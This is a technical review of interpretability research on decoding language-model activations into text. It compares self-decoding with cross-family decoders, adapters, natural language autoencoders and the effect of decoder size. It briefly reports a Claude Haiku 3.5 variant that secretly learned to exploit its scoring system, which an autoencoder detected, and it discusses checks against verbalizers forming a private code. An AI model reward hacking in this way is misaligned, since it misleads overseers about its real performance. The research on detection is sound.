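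A random matrix that goes from 4,096 dimensions to 8,192 almost never maps two different vectors to the same one. The 70B model with random projections therefore received all the information in each activation, but in a form it could hardly use. Pre-training the projection added no new descriptions to the training data, but it raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, the score on differences from 12.2 to 20.6, and the simulator score for SAE features from 39.5 to 45.2. A large part of the 70B model's apparent weakness came from the projection, and a better one might raise its scores further.

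Two missing controls would help interpret these results. Having the 70B model read its own activations would show how well it does the task when it has nothing to translate. Having the 8B model read its own activations through a randomly initialized projection would show how much the projection hurts performance when the decoder is otherwise ideal. Without these controls, the results support only the narrow conclusion that being nine times larger did not make up for an imperfect translation under this training method. In a different experiment, a larger outside decoder scored higher than self-decoding.

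In one appendix result, greater ability seems to help. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the subject. Trained to describe its own features, Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 with the judge. Its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests, scored 57.1 on the same features, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The instruction-tuned version therefore explained Gemma-2-9B far better than Gemma-2-9B explained itself, which contradicts the hypothesis if taken literally. Li and colleagues suggest that the skills gained in instruction tuning outweighed a small loss of alignment between the activations. With Llama, the instruction-tuned version was no better by the judge's scores and slightly worse by simulator score.

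### Similar activations may be enough

The Llama results show a milder version of the same problem. Llama-3-8B, a different model with the same architecture and similar training, described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. If a model's advantage came from special knowledge of itself, a different model should not share it. Li and colleagues suggest that a decoder does better the more its activations resemble the subject model's.

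They checked this by running each decoder and the subject on the same texts and comparing the activations. By a measure based on dot products, similarity to the subject's activations was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for its Instruct version, 21% for the 70B model after the pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Description quality generally rises with similarity. The main exception is the 70B model's good simulator score on SAE features.

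The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes only a handful of models, two of which are near-copies of the subject. The figure for Qwen3-8B also compares raw coordinates, which we shouldn't expect two separately trained models to share. It would be close to zero even if Qwen3-8B represented all the same concepts in rotated form. The 70B model's figure, by contrast, was calculated after a step designed to raise it.

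The way the method works is a better reason to accept the similarity account. A layer's activations and the embeddings belong to the same residual stream, so a vector from a middle layer is in roughly the right coordinates when it goes in at the start of the same model. That isn't the case when it goes into a model from another family. In early experiments, Li and colleagues also tried features from outside the subject model's residual stream, and the decoders struggled to learn to describe them. They suspect that a vector has to go into the same type of location it came from. If so, using the same model isn't sufficient either, and the result depends on whether the vector arrives in a format the decoder already uses.

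Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations follows from the architecture, because a model operates in its own representational space by construction while any other model needs additional alignment. They think this advantage gives no evidence about introspection in the psychological sense, which would require the model to form representations about its own representations. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), an earlier study of models' judgments about language found that similarity between the models explained most of the advantage of same-model reports.

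This is fairly good news for someone who wants to inspect a model, because researchers can try to improve an alignment between activations, whereas they could not give self-knowledge to an outside decoder.

### Learning from fewer examples

Self-decoding also needed much less training data. Li and colleagues retrained the decoders on smaller and smaller samples of the labeled features. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, the decoders had already reached these shares of their final scores:

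| Decoder | SAE features (judge) | SAE features (simulator) | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 24% | 46% | 66% |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 55% | 56% | 55% | 75% |

For full activations, 89% of Llama's final score is about 44. That is already more than double Qwen3-8B's score with the whole dataset, and higher than the nearest-label method's score with the same data. Li and colleagues estimate the gain over the nearest-label method at roughly a hundredfold. This would matter a great deal in practice because good labels are expensive to produce.

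However, Llama-3.1-8B had a head start. The best of its five untrained answers already scored 43.3 on full activations, so the small sample may have mainly taught it to read such vectors reliably on the first attempt. Qwen3-8B had to train a projection that started out random, with about 17 million entries per layer, from around a thousand examples for each layer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* lists the data efficiency of self-explanation as evidence that models have self-knowledge, but the need to train the projection could produce the same curves. A fair comparison would give the outside decoder a pre-trained projection before the labeled training begins. Pre-training the projection takes only unlabeled text, so using a different decoder would remain almost as practical.

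### Predicting what an intervention will do

Li and colleagues also tested two tasks in which the decoder predicts how the subject's output will change. One uses activation patching. The subject reads "Paris is the capital of" and answers "France". The experimenters then replace its activation at one token, across a block of layers, with the average activation from the same place in "Rome is the capital of". The answer may switch to "Italy" or stay the same. The decoder receives the original prompt, which includes a short list of possible answers, the location of the change, and the replacement vector as a soft token. It has to predict whether the answer will change and what it will be.

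In the other task, input ablation, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The decoder reads the question and the hint, but no activations, and predicts what the subject would answer without the hint. The table shows the percentage of the decoder's predictions that were entirely correct.

| Task | Subject | Subject predicts itself | The other model predicts it | Subject, untrained |
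|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

In all four cases, the subject explained itself better than the other model did. The reversed pairing, with Llama as the subject, rules out the explanation that Qwen3-8B is simply the better predictor. Qwen3-8B scored higher on itself than Llama did on itself, but it still scored lower than Llama when Llama was the subject. The two subjects got differently worded hints, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable.

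Very little of this advantage seems to come from reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained the patching decoders without the replacement vector, Qwen3-8B's score on itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Each model predicted itself better without the vector than the other model predicted it with the vector. The largest gap appeared in the hint task, which had no vector to read.

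A simpler explanation is that the decoder can work out its own answer. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would say without the hint by processing the question as usual and reporting the result. Llama would have to learn from examples which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong, and how. Singh and colleagues discuss this kind of self-simulation in connection with an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues. In that experiment, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over other models in predicting its own behavior, but it doesn't require the ability to inspect its own activations.

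It also isn't much use to an investigator who can run the subject model. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, from Song and colleagues, under which a self-report counts as privileged only if it is more reliable than any method available to a third party that needs no more computation. The obvious method for the hint task is to run the subject again without the hint, which is how Li and colleagues obtained the correct answers.

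### Later tests of the self-advantage

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, followed up on the hint result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers, with an added penalty that kept its behavior close to the original model's. Its behavior still drifted a little, so on some questions the trained model acted differently from the original. On those questions, its explanations matched its own new behavior 79% of the time, even though its training labels came from the original model's behavior.

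They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the first trained model. The copy's explanations matched that model's behavior 78.5% of the time, whereas the first trained model explained itself with about 88% accuracy. Both started from identical weights, so a difference between model families can't explain the gap. The copy's explanations also matched its own behavior better than the behavior it had been trained to explain. Both findings would be expected if the models answer by simulating themselves.

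This tendency could be a problem for outside decoders, because a decoder trained to explain another model may partly be describing itself. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama's behavior, with a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's own behavior close to the original. Its explanations still fit Qwen3-8B better than Llama. The effect disappeared without the penalty, and one of their tests, which varied the learning rate, went against their account of when the effect appears.

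In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that models had no advantage in explaining themselves on a broader task. An AI agent searched real conversations for odd behavior and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer them, each about itself and about the other, with 23,944 examples in each of the four training sets. Neither model answered questions about itself better than the other model did.

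Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from the hint result, since the models are nearly the same. They suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found none in a hint task with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They also suggest that a more varied task may need more data before an advantage can emerge. Another possible reason is that the broader task is harder for a model to simulate. The hint task only requires the model to work out one letter, while the broader task would require it to anticipate how often a behavior appears across many long responses before answering with a single word. If it can't do that, it has to rely on general patterns in the training data, which another model can learn equally well. Barez and colleagues cite a similar negative result, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature,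 which controls how random their output is, no better than they guessed that of other models.

On the broader task, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model from Anthropic, answered the same questions from the transcript alone, without training on either subject or access to their activations. The four trained models approached or matched its accuracy, but none exceeded it.

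## Can one trained decoder read models from different families?

A decoder built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, can answer questions about activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models, from three other companies. On the Llama and Gemma models, its answers score nearly as well as those of decoders built from the models being read. However, researchers have to train a separate adapter for each model before the decoder can read it.

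In an earlier attempt, *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) trained phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, to answer yes-or-no questions about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They prompted Llama with several examples of a behavior, such as writing negative movie reviews, then copied its activations into phi-2's input in place of placeholder tokens. They tested phi-2 on a question it hadn't been trained on, whether Llama was lying. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. After training on sentiment questions alone, phi-2 scored about 75%, but after training that also covered emotion and language identification, it scored only about 50%. Each score is an average of just two runs. Phi-2 evidently got some information out of another family's activations, but the amount depended heavily on the training data.

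### Turning one activation into 64 soft tokens

The decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) answers open questions. Its adapter learns from text, whereas the earlier learned maps needed matched pairs of activations. The adapter learns to produce vectors that help the decoder write the right words, so the two models can split text into tokens differently.

In the default setup, the subject is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 27 and the decoder is Qwen3-4B. The activation $h$ has 4,096 numbers, while each vector in the decoder's input has 2,560. The adapter first applies an affine map to $h$ and cuts the long output into eight context vectors, $c_1$ to $c_8$, with 2,560 numbers each. It also has 64 query vectors, which it learns during training and which start out the same for every activation. Each query then gathers information from the context vectors through attention. In simplified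 form, query $q_j$ becomes

$$q_j' = q_j + \sum_{m=1}^{8} \alpha_{jm}\, V c_m$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_{jm}$ depend on how well the query matches each context vector. The adapter does this twice, with a small feed-forward network after each round. The 64 resulting vectors are the soft tokens, and they go into the decoder's input ahead of the question.

A linear map from 4,096 numbers to a single vector of 2,560 would give some different activations the same output. The eight context vectors together have 20,480 numbers, so the first step can keep every difference between activations. Later steps may still lose some differences, but the vector sizes don't make this unavoidable. The adapter is also nonlinear, so it can respond to combinations of properties that a linear map would treat separately.

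Using more soft tokens doesn't always improve the answers. With a simpler type of adapter, validation loss (lower is better) rose from 1.683 with 8 soft tokens to 1.688 with 64 and 1.741 with 128. Eight soft tokens already contain more numbers than the activation, so the extra ones may have had little information to add. None of these experiments used only one soft token, so they don't measure how much the method gains from having several.

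Each adapter works for one layer of one subject model, and the default version has about 241 million parameters. Covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 7.7 billion adapter parameters, nearly as many as the model has.

### Training in two stages

In the first stage, the researchers freeze the decoder and train only the adapter. The subject model reads a short text, and they save its activation at token $i$. The adapter turns this into soft tokens $z_{1:n} = A_\phi(h_i)$, where $\phi$ stands for the adapter's weights. The decoder then has to reproduce the text $t_0, \dots, t_i$ from the soft tokens, and training minimizes

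$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} \log p\,(t_j \mid z_{1:n},\, t_{<j})$$

While predicting each token, the decoder also sees the correct tokens before it, $t_{<j}$. It can often predict "of" after "Diana, Princess" from those tokens alone. The adapter lowers the loss mainly by supplying information the decoder can't infer from grammar and the preceding words, such as the name at the beginning.

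The second stage trains the adapter together with a LoRA on the decoder. The decoder now receives the soft tokens and a question $x$, and has to produce the answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p\,(y_j \mid z_{1:n},\, x,\, y_{<j})$$

The first stage uses about 469,000 texts, and the second uses about 950,000 question-answer pairs. The texts are at most 64 tokens long and include Wikipedia openings, news, scientific abstracts, tweets, movie reviews and requests to chatbots. Another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the questions and answers. It was told not to name the subject of a Wikipedia text in the question, so for a text about Bacqueville, a commune in Normandy, the question is "What country is this place located in?" The decoder has to get the answer, "France", from the soft tokens or guess it.

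The UAV decoder does poorly on kinds of questions it wasn't trained to answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained it only to interpret and summarize texts, then asked it for specific facts. Its BERTScore on the factual questions was 0.143, compared with 0.361 when it was trained on all three tasks. Training it on facts afterwards raised its factual score from 0.143 to 0.366, but lowered its score on the original two tasks from 0.314 to 0.195.

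### Comparison with other decoders

The main test has 1,500 questions about held-out texts, with 700 on facts, 593 on comprehension, and 207 on the gist. The researchers compared UAV with LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which fine-tune the subject model to read its own activations, and with SelfIE and Patchscopes, which involve no training. All four use self-decoding, so they don't have to work across model families.

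| Subject | Method | Decoder | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BERTScore, facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | UAV | Qwen3-4B | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, LoRA reused from Llama | Qwen3-4B | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-4B | Activation Oracles | Qwen3-4B | 0.198 | 0.234 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-4B | SelfIE | Qwen3-4B | 0.064 | −0.199 | −0.343 |
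| Qwen3-4B | Patchscopes | Qwen3-4B | 0.065 | −0.190 | −0.340 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, LoRA reused from Qwen | Qwen3-4B | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.285 | 0.370 | 0.408 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation Oracles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.397 |
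| Llama-3.1-8B | SelfIE | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | −0.136 | −0.285 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patchscopes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.071 | −0.147 | −0.322 |

The negative BERTScores are presumably on a common rescaled version of the measure, in which unrelated sentences score about zero.

When Qwen3-4B reads Llama, it scores within about 0.01 of LatentQA and Activation Oracles, the two trained methods in which Llama reads itself, on both overall measures. Qwen3-4B does this with half as many parameters as Llama, and it comes from a different family.

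When Qwen3-4B reads its own activations, UAV beats Activation Oracles by 0.110 on BERTScore (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.124). Most of this lead comes from the factual questions, on which Activation Oracles scored only 0.158 with Qwen but 0.397 with Llama. Such a large difference suggests a problem specific to the Qwen run rather than a general weakness of Activation Oracles.

UAV leads LatentQA by 0.017, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.026, which is statistically clear but small enough that training details could account for it. LatentQA trained for at most five passes through the data and UAV for at most ten. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also reports in an appendix that the launch settings for the LatentQA runs were no longer in the working copy of the code and still needed checking against archived records. UAV also has a large adapter and an extra stage of training, so its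 lead doesn't show that its design is better.

The gap to the untrained methods is much larger, but this is partly because of answer format. The trained decoders were trained on hundreds of thousands of answers in the style of the reference answers. An untrained model may give a long, roughly correct reply to a question whose reference answer is one word, which sharply lowers its ROUGE-L score. The Patchscopes prompt in this test also seems to have contained only the question, without the example descriptions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SelfIE came much closer to the trained decoders on full activations, although it had five attempts at each description.

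### Reusing the decoder for a new subject

In most of these experiments, the decoders for different models started from the same weights but had different fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B also read activations from Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Yi-1.5-34B, with overall BERTScores between 0.354 and 0.377, but the researchers trained a new LoRA and a new adapter for each model.

Adapter-only transfer is a stricter test. The researchers freeze the LoRA that Qwen3-4B learned while reading one subject model and train only a new adapter for a different subject model. If this works, the decoder's ability to answer questions doesn't depend on which model's activations it learned from.

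Reusing a decoder's LoRA across model families mostly worked. With the LoRA trained to read Qwen3-4B, the decoder's BERTScore on Llama was 0.346, compared with 0.369 after full training on Llama. With the LoRA trained to read Llama, its score on Qwen3-4B was 0.347, slightly higher than the 0.344 it got with the LoRA trained on Qwen3-4B itself.

That second result is probably less surprising than it looks. According to an appendix, the original run in which Qwen3-4B read its own activations used an older training recipe, with a LoRA of about 33 million parameters instead of 132 million. If the table uses that run, the Qwen-trained LoRA was weaker. That would explain why the Llama-trained LoRA could beat it on Qwen3-4B, and why scores fell when the researchers reused the Qwen-trained LoRA for Llama. A rerun with the same recipe for both might show almost no loss in either direction, or a small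 loss in both.

The new adapter still has to learn from examples of the new subject's activations, so the decoder can't read an unfamiliar model straight away. The paper says that "universal" refers only to reusing the decoder. The researchers tried adapter-only transfer between just two subjects, both with the same 4-billion-parameter decoder, so it isn't clear how well it would work with a very different one.

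Still, sharing a frozen decoder would help a researcher compare two subject models. If both use the same LoRA, any difference between the answers has to come from the activations or the adapters, whereas with separate LoRAs it could also come from the fine-tuning.

### What an outside decoder loses

To compare self-decoding with cross-decoding, the researchers scored both decoders on the same 1,500 questions and averaged the differences in score. They estimated the uncertainty of that average with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of questions from the test, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the average difference. The range covering 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

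For Llama-3.1-8B, self-decoding scores 0.012 higher on ROUGE-L than decoding with Qwen3-4B, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.022. It scores 0.010 higher on BERTScore, where the interval just touches zero. Self-decoding got the higher ROUGE-L score on 53.5% of the questions, so its lead barely predicts which decoder will do better on any one question.

The Llama comparison also changes the decoder's size, from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion. The Gemma-3-4B comparison is cleaner because the two decoders are similar in size. Self-decoding scored 0.004 higher on ROUGE-L (interval −0.006 to 0.015) and 0.004 lower on BERTScore (−0.014 to 0.006). These results make a large advantage for self-decoding unlikely, at least on these questions, though they don't prove that the two decoders are equally good.

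These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, but retraining might also produce a slightly different decoder. When the researchers did five training runs on about half the data, the validation loss stayed between 1.841 and 1.844. They did not repeat the comparison between self-decoding and cross-decoding.

Another possible bias favors the outside decoder. Qwen3-14B wrote the reference answers, and a decoder from the same family may imitate its phrasing more easily. Any such advantage is probably small after training on 950,000 examples of that phrasing, but the differences being compared are also small.

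The gap is far smaller than in Li and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-8B scored less than half as high as Llama on Llama's full activations. Li and colleagues had trained their decoders only on SAE features, while UAV's decoders trained on full activations from the start, and their adapters first learned to reconstruct hundreds of thousands of texts. The tasks and scores also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training can largely fix a poor alignment between two models' activations.

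### Why facts suffer more than topics

Almost all of Llama's advantage in reading itself comes from the factual questions:

| Questions | Number | ROUGE-L, Llama-3.1-8B reads | ROUGE-L, Qwen3-4B reads | BERTScore, Llama-3.1-8B reads | BERTScore, Qwen3-4B reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 700 | 0.295 | 0.265 | 0.421 | 0.402 |
| Comprehension | 593 | 0.286 | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.353 |
| Gist | 207 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.317 | 0.319 |

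The researchers suggest that small alignment errors affect facts more than topics. Suppose the vectors for two princesses are 2 units apart, and both are about 20 units from the vector for a football club. If the adapter places an activation 3 units from where it should be, the decoder may name the wrong princess but will still describe a royal. Topics are easier to recover because the alternatives are further apart. Questions about topics also tend to accept a wider range of answers, whereas a question about a date or a name usually has only one correct answer.

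In one error, UAV named the wrong district when asked which part of Osaka a place was in. In another, it gave "the starflower" as another name for Robin's plantain, a North American wildflower. It also gave Strom Thurmond's party in a 1960 election as Republican, although according to the text he won the Democratic primary.

Poor alignment can't be the only reason UAV confuses similar entities, since it also confuses them when Qwen3-4B reads its own activations. The researchers suggest that in some of these cases the activation didn't fully preserve the detail, so no decoder could read it reliably.

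Decoder size is another possible explanation. The gap on facts was clearest for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and in both cases the self-decoder was larger than the outside one. In the same paper, larger decoders do better on facts even with the same subject. When Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as Llama-3.1-8B, read Llama's activations, it closed most of the overall gap on ROUGE-L (0.283 against 0.286) but none of it on BERTScore (0.368 against 0.379). Decoder size may therefore explain part of Llama's advantage, but these scores don't show how much.

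### Natural language autoencoders

UAV learns from questions with known answers, so all its training concerns information that someone could find in the text. A researcher who wants to know why a model behaved oddly may not know what to ask. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained decoders without questions. Both models in the pair start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of a few paragraphs, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

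$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because it samples words from its predicted probabilities and the error doesn't directly show how to change those choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

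They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its usual way of writing. They also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French before reconstruction. The scores fell only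 slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one experiment, the verbalizer read Claude Opus 4.6 just before it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Opus's activation. When this change was strong enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it suggests that the description captured something Opus was using to plan its rhyme.

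The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were correct most often, followed by names, then quotations and other details. UAV also has difficulty with facts, but this verbalizer began as a copy of the subject, so a mismatch between families can't explain its errors. Reconstruction may reward a plausible wrong detail, because naming a related source probably produces an activation closer to the right one than naming none. Consistent with this, deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, but less than deleting true ones.

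Like a UAV adapter, a natural language autoencoder reads one layer of one model, and the choice of layer can greatly affect its descriptions. Researchers tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive. Those from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned specific habits that resulted from it.

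Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using one verbalizer for several models would save a lot of work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully, and such versions already have nearly the same activations.

### A Gemma verbalizer reading Qwen features

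In 2026, an independent researcher posted an informal experiment online that tested the harder case of two unrelated families. It built on an observation by Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that a verbalizer can sometimes describe an SAE feature when given the feature's direction in place of a full activation, although this input is unlike anything in its training. Some of the descriptions matched the texts on which the feature was most active. Lin and Chanin say they have no idea why this works, and stress that they did not test it formally.

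The independent researcher used the verbalizers that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 and Gemma-3-27B at layer 41, which are at roughly the same relative depth. The researcher ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both models and averaged each model's activations over each sentence, then used ridge regression on 80% of these pairs to fit a map from Qwen's activation space to Gemma's. On the remaining 20%, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's own.

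The researcher took 45 Qwen features on subjects such as war, music, cooking and medicine, and had Qwen's verbalizer describe each one. The map then carried the same features into Gemma's space, and Gemma's verbalizer described them there. To compare the descriptions, a separate small model turned each one into a vector. If $b_i$ is the vector for Qwen's description of feature $i$ and $c_i$ is the one for Gemma's, the score for that feature is

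$$\text{lift}_i = \cos(c_i, b_i) - \frac{1}{44}\sum_{j \neq i}\cos(c_i, b_j)$$

The second term corrects for all such descriptions sounding somewhat alike. If Gemma's descriptions were unrelated to the features, the average lift would be about zero. It was 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.207.

The lift rose to 0.209 (interval 0.161 to 0.257) when the researcher mixed each mapped feature with a background vector, the average of Gemma's activations on 100 sentences in several languages. A feature direction alone looks unlike a real activation, and the background vector may make it more like the verbalizer's normal input. This interval overlaps with the first one, and it is hard to say how much the background vector helped without a direct test on the same features.

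So a linear map from Qwen to Gemma preserves some meaning, but as with UAV, mostly the topic. The 45 features were deliberately chosen from different subjects, so a description could score well just by being about the right subject, such as food rather than war. Gemma described one feature that stood for food and recipes in general as being about cooking mushrooms, so someone who saw only those descriptions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Qwen.

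The small number of sentences may have contributed to this drift. Each Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 numbers, but the researcher fitted the map on only 800 sentences, and a ridge map can output only combinations of the target vectors it was fitted on. If few of those sentences mentioned food, the map had few food-related vectors to combine, and its output for the general idea may have been made from those few specific examples.

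This experiment also tested only one pair of models. Its write-up exists in two versions with the same numbers, so the second version is not a replication. The researcher mentions an earlier success with Llama-3.1-8B, but only for a feature or two.

The result also can't show that Gemma-3-27B, which has almost four times as many parameters as Qwen, reads Qwen's features better than Qwen does, because the lift measures agreement with Qwen's own verbalizer. If Qwen's description of a feature were wrong and Gemma's were right, the disagreement would lower Gemma's score. A fairer test would score both descriptions by how well they predict where the feature is active in new text, as the simulator score does.

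## Does decoding improve as the decoder, or the model being read, gets larger?

When four decoders of different sizes read the same Llama model, the largest gave the best answers. There is less evidence that a larger subject (the model being read) is easier to decode. The subjects that researchers have compared differ in family as well as size, and most work on large models has increased the size of the decoder along with the subject.

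### What a larger decoder can and cannot gain

A decoder sees the source text only through the activation. If $x$ is the text, $h$ the activation and $\hat y$ the decoder's answer to a given question, then

$$I(x;\hat y) \le I(x;h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This rule is called the data processing inequality, and it holds for decoders of any size. A decoder can add true facts from its training, such as the year Diana died, but if two texts produce the same activation, no decoder can tell which of them the subject was reading.

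For short texts, this limit may rarely matter. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes 17 bits, and specifying a 64-token text takes at most about 1,090 bits. The activation's 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, could hold about 65,500 bits. The activation may still have lost much of the text, but it has plenty of room for information that a decoder fails to use.

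Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined the part that a reader can use in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of functions a certain kind of reader can compute, and let $A$ be the correct answer. In slightly simplified notation, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to A) = L_{\mathcal V}(A) - L_{\mathcal V}(A \mid h)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal V}(A \mid h)$ is the lowest average loss that any function in $\mathcal V$ can reach when predicting the answer from the activation, and $L_{\mathcal V}(A)$ is the lowest that any function in $\mathcal V$ can reach without the activation.

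For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The text is about a person if the signs match and about a place if they differ. A linear probe can do no better than assign 50% to each option. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the activation, so the usable information is zero. A reader that can multiply the two numbers gets $+1$ for every person and $-1$ for every place, so its loss is zero and the usable information is 1 bit. If an adapter did the multiplication first, the linear probe could read the result. Processing can therefore make information more usable even though it can't create any.

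If a larger decoder can compute everything a smaller one can, its best possible loss is at least as low. But it may also guess better without the activation, so a lower loss doesn't mean it gets more out of the activation. Suppose a small decoder's loss on a set of questions is 3.0 without the activation and 1.6 with it, while a large decoder's losses are 2.6 and 1.5. The large decoder gives better answers, but the activation lowers its loss by only 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the small one.

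The definition also assumes the best function in the set, but training may not find it, since the data is limited and the training settings have to be chosen. The settings can matter a great deal. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoders could tell which gender a model had secretly learned to assume its user was. One version of their decoder was right 91% of the time with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. A badly trained larger decoder could easily score below a well-trained smaller one, so scores need not rise steadily with size.

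### Four Qwen decoders reading one Llama model

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) comes closest to a controlled test of decoder size. It trained Qwen3 decoders of four sizes to answer questions about activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same data and almost the same settings for each.

| Decoder | Validation loss | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
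| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.388 |

Token F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, in any order, and chrF similarly compares short strings of characters. The validation losses mean that the smallest decoder gave correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 15%, and the largest about 22%.

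Each doubling of size lowers the loss by about 0.10 between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and by 0.07 to 0.08 above that. Repeated training runs differed by only about 0.003, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain these drops.

The paper reports that the 8B decoder has a lower loss than the 4B decoder. In its table, the 8B decoder also does better on three of the four generation metrics and is behind by only 0.001 on BERTScore. The text, however, says that the 8B decoder does worse on all the generation metrics, and concludes that a larger decoder doesn't guarantee better answers. When the researchers compared other pairs of decoders on the same 1,500 questions, the 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.01. The gaps between the 4B and 8B decoders on the generation metrics are no bigger than that, so these results don't establish that the 8B decoder gives better or worse answers.

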